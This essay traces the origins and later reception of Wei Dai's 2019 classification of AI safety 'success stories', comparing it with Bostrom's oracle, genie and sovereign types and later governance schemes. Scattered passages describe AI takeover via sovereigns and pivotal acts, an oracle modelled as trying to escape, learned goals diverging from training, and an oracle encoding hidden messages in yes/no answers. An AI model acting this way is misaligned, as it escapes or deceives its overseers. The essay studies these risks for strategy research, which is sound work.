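The reply pointed to the row on controlled access, which does concern deployment, and agreed that more detail would help. It also attributed some of the confusion to Wei Dai having named each story after the kind of AI in it. "Sovereign Singleton" could mean the AI alone or the AI together with the other conditions needed for it to lead to a good future, such as a fast takeoff.

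## What the 2019 classification kept, dropped and added

Wei Dai had argued about several of the ideas in his five stories for years before he listed them. He said where some of them came from, but for others the only evidence is a borrowed word or a resemblance to an earlier writer's proposal. He wrote that the stories were "listed in roughly the order in which they first came to my attention". This helps to test each possible source, because the stories near the top should have the earliest sources.

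### Where each story came from

| 2019 story | Earlier idea it resembles | Evidence for a link | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | The Singularity Institute's Friendly AI; Bostrom's sovereign | Author's statement that "Friendly AI" is another name for it; borrowed term "sovereign" | Very strong for the Institute, moderate for Bostrom |
| Pivotal Tool | Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI and pivotal act; Karnofsky's tool | Citation of Arbital and borrowed terms; the shared word "tool" | Very strong for Yudkowsky, weak for Karnofsky |
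| Corrigible Contender | Christiano's act-based agent | Borrowed terms, which Wei Dai and Christiano were debating that month | Strong |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Shah's norm-following AI | Author's statement | Strong for Shah, moderate for any one text |
| Research Assistant | The oracle in Wei Dai's 2011 exchange with Armstrong; Karnofsky's use of a tool to design a Friendly AI | Resemblance only | Weak |

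The Sovereign Singleton is the easiest scenario to trace. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai dates his arguments against the Institute's plan to 2004, ten years before Bostrom's book. He could have taken the word "sovereign" from the book, but not the scenario. Even the word may have come from elsewhere, since Tallinn was using it by 2011 and Arbital used it later.

The Pivotal Tool comes from Yudkowsky's next plan, task-directed AGI. In 2025, Wei Dai counted this as Yudkowsky's third idea. The first was to build AGI as fast as possible and assume it would have good values by default, and the second was the sovereign Friendly AI. The first two stories on the 2019 list are therefore in the order in which Yudkowsky adopted them. A commenter in the same discussion thought MIRI had changed its aim around 2016, but wasn't sure. Yudkowsky had written the idea down by then,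 because Arbital's typology, which he last edited on 30 December 2015, has an entry for task-directed AGI.

Karnofsky probably contributed at most the word "tool" to the "Pivotal Tool" story. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Karnofsky wrote that a tool-AGI "has no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind". A task-directed AGI pursues the goals its users give it, so it is the kind of system he was contrasting with a tool. The word "tool" is also too common to be good evidence of borrowing. "Pivotal Tool" was a poor name by Wei Dai's standard. When a commenter suggested alliterative names such as "Pivotal Performer", he replied that he mostly wanted clearer names, with some consideration for historical precedent.

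The post doesn't mention Christiano, but the Corrigible Contender combines several of his ideas, including the reliance on short-term preferences and the competition for influence. Someone could arrive at any one of these independently, but would be much less likely to combine them all under the name "corrigible" without drawing on his work.

Wei Dai credited Shah with the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, but Shah's post on norms doesn't include the treaty between governments that the story depends on. When Wei Dai raised this, he said he seemed to recall someone discussing global coordination in connection with this kind of scenario. He and Shah established who had probably suggested the story, but not who had added the treaty.

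The Research Assistant comes last in the list, which is evidence against an early source for it. Wei Dai himself suggested in 2011 using an oracle to develop brain emulation, and Karnofsky proposed in 2012 using a tool to study Friendly AI. If either proposal had been the source, the story should have come second, ahead of Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI. Wei Dai may have put it last because it is only a step towards the other stories, or because he had later proposals in mind. The post links to two examples but doesn't say that he got the idea from them.

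Wei Dai had encountered the idea of comparing routes to superhuman intelligence long before Bostrom published his castes. In the 2025 discussion he credited *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, with presenting human enhancement as one of several routes. Reading Vinge at college had led him to expect entire academic disciplines devoted to choosing between them.

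The closest precedent for the form of the 2019 post is Arbital's typology, which groups AIs partly by whether they are "only desirable given particular background assumptions". Wei Dai's table lists assumptions of this kind, such as a large lead or a treaty. He linked to another Arbital page, so he may well have seen the typology, but nothing in his post shows that he did.

### Five stories with the same ending

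Wei Dai's success stories differ in how people reach a good outcome, whereas Bostrom sorted AIs by type. The outcome is the same in every story because Wei Dai defined a success story as a scenario in which safety research contributes to a good one.

The physicist Max Tegmark sorted outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017) summarises Tegmark's twelve futures in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because they respect property rights. In the "egalitarian utopia", nobody has property rights and everyone has a guaranteed income. In the "zookeeper" future, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals. In three other futures, something prevents people from ever building a superintelligence. In "1984", a surveillance state bans some AI research, in "reversion", people return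 to pre-technological life, and in "self-destruction", humanity dies out from another cause, such as nuclear war.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark asked people online to vote for which of these futures they preferred. People voting on Wei Dai's list would instead be judging which story was most likely to work.

One of Wei Dai's stories can lead to several of Tegmark's worlds. A Sovereign Singleton that takes over and does what its designers hoped might become Tegmark's "benevolent dictator", which everybody knows is running society under strict rules, though most people approve. It might instead become his "protector god", which intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. Life would feel very different in these two worlds, but both belong in the same column of Wei Dai's table, with the same seven entries.

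A single entry in the table can cover very different situations. Wei Dai's "Yes" for strong global coordination would apply to a treaty that lets inspectors visit large data centres or to the surveillance state in "1984". In his story, the restrictions are meant to last only until researchers know how to build a safe AGI, whereas in Tegmark's they are permanent. The table has no row for how governments enforce the restrictions or when they lift them, and someone who cares about civil liberties would want to know both before calling the story a success.

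Tegmark's "gatekeeper" causes a similar difficulty. It is a superintelligence whose only purpose is to prevent anyone from creating another one, while otherwise interfering as little as possible. Preventing hostile superintelligences is one of Arbital's candidates for a pivotal act. Tegmark's gatekeeper also blocks technological progress forever, so people might disagree about whether it was a success.

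The controlled access row comes closest to describing a resulting world, because it shows whether a few people or many would have the safe AI. But even that row records an assumption about how the story unfolds. David Krueger disputed Wei Dai's "Yes" for the Sovereign Singleton because he thought the answer depended on whether researchers who had aligned one AI with one user would soon learn how to align many AIs with many users. The table doesn't cover whether everyone would share in the benefits once the sovereign was running.

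Tegmark's scheme doesn't classify futures purely by outcome either. He named several of them, including the zookeeper and the gatekeeper, after the AI's role. But his descriptions are mostly about how people would live, and he discussed takeovers and slow takeoffs in a separate chapter before the one on the aftermath.

Wei Dai's table is best understood as classifying success stories by what they require. Two of its rows, on autonomy and the difficulty of the safety work, are about the AI. The other five are about people and circumstances, including how reliable the people are, how far ahead the project is and whether governments cooperate. The success stories are still named after the AI, as a commenter complained, which makes the scheme look more like Bostrom's than it is.

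*Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?*, a question posted in 2022, objected that Wei Dai had described the form of the AI "without mentioning the pathways". The questioner wanted to know where people would develop the AI, and how long the first one capable of a pivotal act would still depend on human infrastructure. The questioner overlooked the five rows that are not about the AI, but was right that the table doesn't give a sequence of events. For instance, it shows that a Pivotal Tool needs a large lead, but not whether the project must have that lead when it starts building the AI, finishes testing it or gives the order.

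### One machine in several stories

A type such as oracle, genie or sovereign can apply to a machine by itself. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 15*, a reader applied Bostrom's types to existing technology. Pocket calculators and Google's search engine were oracles, industrial robots and GPS driving assistants were genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars were sovereigns. People could disagree about route planners, since Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool was Google Maps. Nobody could assign a calculator by itself to a success story, because a success story also includes people who use the machine for something.

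Bostrom's castes and Wei Dai's success stories don't match one to one. An oracle can be a Pivotal Tool if its owners use it for one decisive act, or a Research Assistant if they use it to speed up their work. Wei Dai also allows the Research Assistant to be an AI that imitates a human researcher, or a narrow program that earns money to pay for research. The money-making program might not fit any of Bostrom's castes very well.

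Bostrom's genie also splits between two of the 2019 success stories. Yudkowsky turned it into the task-directed AGI, which Wei Dai made part of the Pivotal Tool. But someone who had avoided the word "genie" mainly because it sounded unprofessional reread Bostrom's chapter and thought the term came close to Christiano's act-based agents, the model for the Corrigible Contender. If both comparisons are right, the genie caste covers both an AI that needs a very large lead and one that needs none.

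People can agree on a success story while imagining different AI systems. Krueger took the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver to be roughly an AI trained by episodic reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards over a series of separate attempts at a task. He would have rated its autonomy as medium, but Wei Dai rated it low. Wei Dai's description requires only that the AIs be relatively safe and limited, so many designs might qualify.

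Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services is hard to fit into the classification for a related reason. In Drexler's model, agents are only one class of product among many AI services, so the story can't be named after a single AI. A table with one AI per column probably didn't make it easier for Wei Dai to picture the model as a success story.

### Two questions in the names

Wei Dai got his two omitted stories, the Sovereign Contender and the Corrigible Singleton, by swapping the halves of two names on his list. This works because the first half tells readers how far the AI defers to people, and the second half tells them whether it has rivals. Most of the other stories also have a place when both questions are applied to them:

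| How much the AI does without people | No effective rivals | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | Sovereign Singleton | Sovereign Contender (omitted) |
| Medium autonomy | Corrigible Singleton (omitted) | Corrigible Contender |
| Low autonomy | Pivotal Tool | Research Assistant |

The Pivotal Tool's placement in the table is approximate, because it has no rivals only if the project has a large enough lead and the pivotal act prevents others from catching up. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver doesn't fit in either column, because other developers still exist but governments restrict what they can build.

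Bostrom's names describe how much an AI defers to its users, not whether it has rivals. A sovereign may rule the world or do an office job, as Katja Grace pointed out, so Wei Dai needed "Singleton" to show which he meant. Designers can decide how much an AI should defer, but whether it has rivals depends more on takeoff speed, how close the competitors are and what governments do.

Bostrom's readers had already raised the subjects of Wei Dai's rows on leads and coordination. In 2014, Grace suggested further research on how well genies would prosper in a world with many sovereigns. In *Superintelligence 16*, the reading group's discussion of tools, someone asked whether there was any better answer to competitive pressure than a treaty against moving from tools to agents. One participant replied that people might need tool AI for only about ten years, so the arrangement wouldn't have to be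 stable for long. Wei Dai's contribution was to apply these subjects to every story, so that people could compare a plan that needs a treaty with one that needs a head start.

### A company with a safe oracle

Suppose an AI company is six months ahead of its nearest competitor and has an oracle that does nothing but answer questions truthfully.

By Bostrom's comparison, the company has chosen well. It can isolate the oracle completely, give it modest goals and check some of its answers. The oracle also needs less understanding of human intentions than a genie would. But it could give the company enough power to dominate the world, and *From Superinelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter, lists only "limited protection against foolish use by operator".

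Bostrom's comparison would also lead the company to ask what it means by "safe". A participant in *Superintelligence 16* pointed out that many questions have no simple true answer. If the directors ask how to respond to a competitor, the oracle has to choose which facts and options to mention. Its choice may determine what the company does, and the participant described an oracle with that kind of influence as "moonlighting as a sovereign".

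With Wei Dai's table, the company first has to decide what the oracle is for. If it wants a pivotal act, the safety work is of medium difficulty, reliance on human safety is high, and the company needs a large lead. If it wants a Research Assistant, the difficulty is low, reliance on human safety is medium, and the lead needed is small. The company can also give up less capability for safety, with that entry changing from "Yes" to "Some". These four of the seven entries change even though the oracle is the same. In both cases, autonomy is low, no global coordination is needed, and only a few people have access.

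The change in the safety rating is the hardest to justify, since the machine hasn't changed. Perhaps a pivotal act would require the company to trust answers it can't check, while a research team can often test a suggestion before relying on it.

If governments agreed to restrict AI, the company could use the same oracle to find new medicines, which would fit the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story. The company would then not need a lead over its competitors, but the story would fail if the agreement failed. If the company sold access to everyone, none of the three stories would fit, because each assumes that only a few people can use the AI.

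| Question about the oracle | Bostrom's comparison | Wei Dai's table |
|---|---|---|
| Can people isolate it and limit its goals? | Yes | No entry |
| Can people catch it lying? | Sometimes, by checking samples or using several oracles | No entry |
| How much depends on its owners? | A great deal, since it could make them dominant | High for a pivotal act, medium for research |
| How far ahead must the company be? | No answer | Far ahead for a pivotal act, slightly ahead for research |
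| Can the company accept a weaker oracle that is safer? | No answer | Yes for a pivotal act, to some extent for research |
| What would the world be like afterwards? | No answer | No answer |

The company needs both schemes, because time spent on checks shortens its lead. Bostrom explains why checking a random sample of 300 answers is a sensible precaution, and Wei Dai's table shows why the company might not have time for it. If each check takes one team a day, a single team needs about ten months, and the company loses its six-month lead before the checks are done. With ten teams, it finishes in a month and keeps most of the lead.

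### Faults inside the machine

Wei Dai's scheme leaves out most of Bostrom's account of how a design's own workings can make it fail. Bostrom had described how a tool's internal search might produce a plan to gain resources, how an oracle's goals might stop making sense when its picture of the world changed, and how a genie might prevent anyone from giving it a new order. The 2019 table has only one row for all of these, Wei Dai's own estimate of how difficult the safety problems are.

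An old argument of Yudkowsky's, which Grace reproduced in *Superintelligence 15*, shows why even an oracle might have such faults. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" wanted to answer, and relied on a watch bought to tell the time and a skill learned in infancy, even though they don't seem to be pursuing a goal. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, what knowledge to acquire and which of countless possible answers to give, though someone who sees only the questions and answers will miss this.

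A participant in *Superintelligence 16* gave a more ordinary example, a future version of Google Maps that gives drivers different routes to prevent traffic jams. It has information about where each driver likes to go, and it improves itself by learning from what drivers do. Someone who asks for the way to the airport gets the route that works best for the whole system. The program might learn to send people past places where they like to stop, presumably because this takes their cars off the road for a while. If it doesn't penalise routes on which drivers fail to arrive, it might even favour roads with more accidents. Its autonomy is low in Wei Dai's sense, since a human approves every journey by driving it, but the drivers can't see what is wrong with the routes.

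Researchers still worried about faults like these in 2019. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, published that year, dealt with the possibility that training could produce an AI whose goals differ from the ones its developers were training for. Such a fault could make any of the stories that use a powerful AI fail, which may be why it is easy to leave out of a table meant to show how the stories differ.

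Wei Dai's table keeps some of Bostrom's concerns in another form. Bostrom had pointed out that nobody could take control of a sovereign once it was running, whereas an oracle or genie would go on obeying whoever was in charge. The table's ratings for human safety, low for the Sovereign Singleton and high for the Pivotal Tool, preserve that contrast. But *Superintelligence* also lists a "great necessity of getting it right on the first try" for sovereigns. The table rates the difficulty of the safety work as "Very High" but doesn't show whether there is only one chance to get it right.

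The loss matters most for the Research Assistant, which Wei Dai thought looked particularly attractive. He rated its safety problems as low. That rating is plausible for a narrow program that trades shares to pay for more computers, but much harder to defend for an oracle that does original AI research, because that work might require the powerful, open-ended search that Bostrom feared could turn a tool into an agent.

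## What strategists did with success stories after 2019

Later writers used the Research Assistant more than any other story on Wei Dai's list. Its low safety rating is also the hardest on the list to defend. The list as a whole attracted less attention, with about 23 posts and comments linking to it by May 2026, including some duplicates. People kept comparing routes to a good future, but most drew up their own categories.

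### How readers received the list

Some of the people who linked to the post built on it, some assessed it, and some only mentioned it. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, from January 2020, only mentions it, in a discussion of the many different reasons researchers gave to worry about AI. Shah wasn't sure what an outsider should conclude from this variety. It might weaken the case for worry, because researchers believed different arguments and were aiming for different "success stories", or strengthen it, because there were so many possible sources of danger.

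The draft summary for Shah's newsletter described the success stories as alternatives whose chances of success depend on background assumptions, such as whether countries can coordinate, and recommended mapping them to help set research priorities.

LessWrong reviews each year's posts after a delay, so that readers can nominate, criticise and vote on the ones that have lasted. According to the Alignment Forum's *2019 Nominations*, Wei Dai's post had two nominations, the minimum for going forward, and one review. Only three of the 28 posts listed had more than two nominations, so the low count doesn't show indifference.

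One reader called the post an excellent overview and strategy research in its own right. The reader was surprised it had drawn so few comments and so little further research, and wanted someone to expand it into a book or website and keep it up to date. Another reader thought researchers needed some idea of what alignment is "for" before they could tell which directions looked promising.

The reviewer, who was from outside the field, felt calmer after seeing the usual stories laid out separately, but couldn't tell whether the ratings were right or whether professionals would find them useful. They suggested adding a survey of which organisations were aiming for which story, and explaining why anyone should trust the author's "opaque assessments". They also thought of testing the list by reading some AI papers and seeing whether it helped to classify them, but said they were too tired.

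In the final vote, 88 people rated 116 posts. LessWrong's *2019 Review* lists the top 15 according to the site's more established users, and Wei Dai's post isn't among them. Christiano's "What failure looks like" came first, though it too had only two nominations on the Alignment Forum's list. *Risks from Learned Optimization* came second. Both describe in detail how AI could go wrong, whereas Wei Dai gave each success story a paragraph and a column of one-word ratings.

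### Two attempts to build on the Research Assistant

*What AI safety problems need solving for safe AI research*, a LessWrong question from November 2019, started from Wei Dai's Research Assistant. The questioner thought people were neglecting this path and asked what could go wrong with assistants built without reinforcement learning. The question described assistants at three levels of ability, which all fall under a single safety rating in Wei Dai's table. The simplest would group blog posts about alignment by subject. A more advanced one would argue with sceptics or look for faults in proposed designs for Friendly AI. The most advanced would invent designs, write the code and try to break its own work.

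One respondent said that the main problem was to keep assistants from systematically misleading people, and that assistants would need to report their uncertainty. The questioner thought researchers could often manage without such reports. Suppose an assistant points out a flaw in a design and says it is 5% likely to matter, when the true figure is 95%. The researcher still learns about a flaw they had missed. If the assistant is too pessimistic, the researcher only wastes some time. This argument works well for an assistant that finds faults, but it doesn't help with one that declares a design safe.

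The questioner also hoped to reach more powerful assistants in steps. People would check the first one by hand, the first would check the second, and so on. But mistakes can build up along the chain. If each check has a 95% chance of being right, and the checks fail independently, ten in a row will all be right only about 60% of the time.

Another commenter doubted that avoiding reinforcement learning would be enough. The commenter thought a large enough system trained only to predict might develop a goal of affecting the world, and guessed that most safety researchers gave this a probability of more than 10%. In support, the commenter cited a 2018 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke that modelled an oracle as an agent whose goal was to escape. The questioner replied that an AI with that goal isn't an oracle, and suspected that researchers had inherited their picture of oracles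 from a time when nobody knew how learning systems would work. Armstrong and O'Rourke had deliberately assumed the worst, because a method that is safe for the most dangerous oracle should be safe for less dangerous ones. The discussion of one of the easiest stories on the list had returned to Karnofsky's old dispute with the Singularity Institute about whether a machine that only gives answers must have goals.

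The clearest use of Wei Dai's post is in Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, from spring 2022. Ought, which was developing a research tool called Elicit, opened the announcement with Wei Dai's question of whether the table was right to make the Research Assistant look so attractive, and showed that prominent researchers disagreed. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, favoured automating that research with AIs aligned well enough for the job. Christiano thought that getting good alignment research out of early AIs was about as important as doing the research directly. Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to do this research would be dangerous because the work itself is so powerful, and he compared asking for a weak AI that could do it to asking for "nonwet water".

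Ought suspected that people might be disagreeing partly because "alignment research" covers very different tasks. If AI can do 70% of the work but can't help with the other 30%, people will still be a bottleneck. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the whole process would be at most about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3), by Amdahl's law, which Gwern had used to argue against tool AI.

To make the disagreement more concrete, Ought offered between $200 and $2,000 for each useful type of task, with two to 20 worked examples. One task was to propose ways of getting an AI to report what it knows, including facts its users can't check, and then to criticise the proposals. In the sample answer, the assistant suggests training the AI to give answers that tell people as much as possible about the world. It then objects that if people can't check whether the dark side of the moon is hotter than usual,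 the AI could use its "yes" or "no" as a code for something else.

A commenter proposed an assistant that would search old writing on alignment for hidden mistakes. It could be useful even if most of its suggestions were worthless, because one real discovery might justify reading thousands of them. The commenter thought this would be very difficult for the language models of 2022, but much easier than making original progress on the hardest problems.

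Ought also preferred tasks that would help alignment more than they helped AI capabilities. Turning a rough proposal into code for an experiment helps both, while checking an argument about human values might mainly help alignment. Wei Dai had allowed Research Assistants to do either kind of research, and his table had no row for the balance between them, so Ought's preference added to his story.

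### Is a less agentic AI safer?

In 2020 Wei Dai used his success stories to question what another researcher meant by "safer". The researcher had described one way AGI might develop and called some versions of it safer than others, without having a particular success story in mind. Wei Dai asked whether "safer" meant more likely to lead eventually to a success story or less likely to cause an immediate catastrophe.

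The researcher answered that the main arguments for AGI being dangerous assume it has properties such as agency, unlimited goals, the ability to improve itself and workings that people can't interpret. These arguments apply less well to an AGI with less of these properties, so it should be safer. The researcher acknowledged that reducing a property might sometimes make an AGI less safe, or might make no difference until the property fell below some threshold.

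Wei Dai thought AGI could go wrong in many separate ways, and that most types of AGI, including those with little agency, were probably unsafe. At best, a few specific designs would be both feasible and safe, and those might well be agents. So he thought it made no sense to call an AGI safer just because it was less agentic.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one project builds an AI with little agency and a 2% chance of causing a disaster. It can't reduce the risk from other projects, which have a 40% chance of causing a disaster later. A second project builds an agent with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, but if it works, it removes the risk from all other projects. The first AI is safer to switch on, but the overall chance of a disaster is about 41% with the first AI (1 − 0.98 × 0.6) and 10% with the second.

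Karnofsky and Bostrom had argued over whether a machine without goals would be dangerous. Wei Dai was asking what would happen after people built the machine, and he would not accept a comparison of two designs that left this out. While explaining what "safer" meant, the researcher had also said that AGIs would probably do most safety work, which was a reason to stay open to success stories that nobody could yet predict. Wei Dai replied that his list already included an AGI able to do this work safely, under the name Research Assistant. The researcher promised to read the list more carefully but still didn't think the original post belonged to that story.

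Donald Hobson's 2019 objection supports the researcher. If most technical work can contribute to most stories, people can usefully study how to make AIs less agentic without choosing a story first. Wei Dai accepted this only in part. I think Hobson's point justifies doing the research, but not calling the resulting AI safer, because its safety depends on who uses it and what their competitors are doing.

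The researcher also doubted that human values were as fragile as Wei Dai feared. Slightly altered pictures fool image classifiers, the researcher argued, but people are much cleverer and keep each other in check. The researcher asked how the values of someone who became absolute ruler of a virtual universe would fail to keep up. A third participant answered that everyone has conflicting moral intuitions about something, and that a person who suddenly gained unlimited power might act irreversibly on the wrong one before having time to decide between them. The researcher wondered whether this meant only that the wrong people might be in charge, or that nobody could be trusted with such power. If the problem was only the wrong people, better institutions might be enough, and the heavy reliance on people in the Pivotal Tool and the Corrigible Contender would be less of a drawback.

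### A research idea without a plan

Readers also wanted success stories from writers who didn't use the term. In a 2019 post, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for considering AIs that don't model people at all. One of Garrabrant's colleagues considered it among the five or so most important posts of the previous five years for AI safety researchers to discuss, and was sad to see it rank so low in the vote. In the discussion under the *2019 Review*, Garrabrant blamed the low ranking on the lack of an alternative. He had told people that nearly every concrete plan for safe AGI relied on detailed models of humans, but had no answer when they asked what to do instead.

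Garrabrant then sketched a plan he admitted was unrealistic. Researchers would learn enough about intelligence to know what they would do with unlimited computing power. Meanwhile, other people would build an AGI that could do engineering without modelling humans, and use its plans to turn Jupiter into a computer. The researchers would run their solution on the resulting computer. In Wei Dai's terms this is a Pivotal Tool, and the AGI resembles Arbital's behaviorist genie.

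He thought it was hard to separate safe from dangerous reasoning about people. It might be much easier to confine an AI to a subject like transistors and notice when it started thinking about anything else. The AI would only need to do enough good to get humanity through the dangerous period. A critic thought the idea was unlikely to work and wished that posts like this one would make a full case for their expected impact.

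Garrabrant worried that people would focus on how unrealistic his plan was rather than on the open question of what to do instead. Asking researchers for success stories creates this risk, because someone with a good idea and no plan may feel obliged to invent a bad plan, and readers may then reject the idea along with the plan.

### Other ways of comparing routes

The person who asked *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?* in 2022 wanted to judge non-technical proposals, and thought that success stories could show whether a proposal was consistent with its author's other beliefs. For example, the questioner had suggested explaining the risks to AI developers so that rival laboratories would cooperate, which is inconsistent with believing that cooperation on regulation is hopeless.

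Karnofsky also wrote scenarios. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on his blog Cold Takes in January 2023, tells a few simplified stories of failure in which the world prepares very little. Developers in these stories test their AIs because they need some degree of safety to sell them. Karnofsky offered the stories as a way to picture what might happen and left the arguments to his other posts. Later that year he wrote a success story in which people avoid catastrophe partly by luck. In 2012 he had asked what kind of machine people should build, but these stories are mostly about how the people around the machine behave.

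Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, sorted strategists by their beliefs. According to his *Components of strategic clarity* (2022), a strategic perspective combines assumptions about technology and politics, a rough idea of what victory would look like, historical analogies, and near-term goals and actions. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, the introduction to his series, Maas promises 15 of these perspectives. His work links to Wei Dai's post and has a similar purpose, since Maas thought many researchers didn't understand which assumptions led their colleagues to choose different projects.

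Maas also asked how much agreement strategists need. They might all adopt one plan, or several groups might follow different plans as long as none undermined another's. He called the second condition "strategic coherence". Andrew Critch's objection to pivotal acts describes a failure of coherence, because one company's plan to disable its rivals would make it harder for others to get those rivals to cooperate. Wei Dai's table doesn't cover such conflicts, since he rated each story as though nobody were attempting the others.

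In *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, Katzke and Bullock (2024) come closer to sorting by outcome. Their "theory of victory" consists of an endgame, in which AI poses a negligible risk to humanity's survival, and a strategy for getting there. They compare this approach to a chess beginner learning one good arrangement of the pieces instead of how to avoid every trap. In a footnote, they call success stories a "related (though distinct)" concept. Wei Dai's Research Assistant wouldn't count as a theory of victory, because it has no endgame of its own.

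Katzke and Bullock suggest that the endgame's expected duration should be at least several hundred or several thousand years. If the risk of failure is the same every year, an expected duration of 1,000 years means a 0.1% chance of failure each year. The endgame would then have about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Katzke and Bullock also want humanity to keep its options open, for instance by having a long reflection before it makes any permanent choices.

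They consider three theories of victory. In the first, countries agree to stop developing AI beyond some limit. In the second, a well-controlled "AI leviathan" prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. In the third, defensive acceleration, governments and developers give priority to technologies that protect people, so that defence stays ahead of attack. None of Wei Dai's stories closely matches the third. The second fits more than one of his categories, because either a single project or a group of cooperating countries could set up the leviathan. The endgame would be the same, but the two routes would belong in different columns of his table, since a single project would need a large lead and a group of countries would need a treaty.

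A commenter thought that a permanent ban would eventually have to cover personal computers, because a laptop might be able to run a dangerous AI as programs become more efficient. But they thought that controlling data centres alone might be enough for 10 or 20 years. This favours the temporary restrictions in Wei Dai's Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, which only have to last until researchers can build a safe AGI.

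LessWrong's *AI Success Models* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists Wei Dai's post alongside Steven Byrnes's "Four visions of Transformative AI success", from January 2024. Byrnes's visions are AIs that help people, AIs that act independently, humans with enhanced brains, and a world that doesn't build transformative AI. The first two are types of AI, much like Bostrom's genie and sovereign, and the third resembles what Wei Dai wanted in 2011.

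Two schemes from 2025 classify political scenarios rather than AI systems. MIRI's governance researchers compared an internationally agreed halt, a national project run by the United States, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, ordered his Plans A to D by how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement, while Plan D assumes a few worried employees doing what they can at a company that doesn't take the problem very seriously. Wei Dai had one yes-or-no row for global coordination, and Greenblatt based his whole scheme on a similar question.

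*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, examines strategies against three risks: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. The last overlaps with Wei Dai's worry about human safety. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, part of an online course, includes the report under the heading "Visions of Victory", with Katzke and Bullock's post as optional reading. In July 2026 the reading list didn't include Wei Dai's post, so new students were meeting the idea through later work.

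### Research assistants at AI companies

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, even though it could fail in many ways. He thought that making superintelligence safe might take a huge amount of work and that there might be very little time. He most feared a world in which AIs greatly speed up work on capabilities while safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans.

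Suppose that, at today's speed, a dangerous AI is six years away and safety researchers also need six years. If AI assistants make capability research three times as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast, the dangerous AI arrives after two years, but the safety work takes four. The assistants have made things worse, even though they did nothing harmful and helped both groups. Wei Dai's table doesn't compare these two speedups.

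OpenAI has made assistants of this kind an official goal. In autumn 2025 it announced that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The goal concerns AI research in general, so reaching it wouldn't show that safety research was keeping up.

There is little evidence that this goal came from Wei Dai's post. The closest documented connection is Ought's announcement, in which Ought quotes Wei Dai's question next to Leike's views and thanks Leike for comments. Leike had very probably seen the question by 2022, then, but Ought quotes him as someone who already favoured the idea. A company that sells AI also has a commercial reason to use it for its own research.

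OpenAI's situation also differs from the one in Wei Dai's story, where a project with a small lead uses assistants to increase it. OpenAI has competitors that can build assistants too. If one company is three months' work ahead and both start working 50% faster, the other can do that work in two months, so the first company's lead is a month shorter.

Wei Dai also assumed that only a few people would have access to the assistants. A company can keep its newest model to itself for a while, but AI companies also sell models that help with programming and research, so their customers and competitors get some of the advantage. The Research Assistant's autonomy may change too. Wei Dai rated it as low, which fits an intern who gets tasks and priorities from people but would poorly describe an automated researcher that chose its own experiments.
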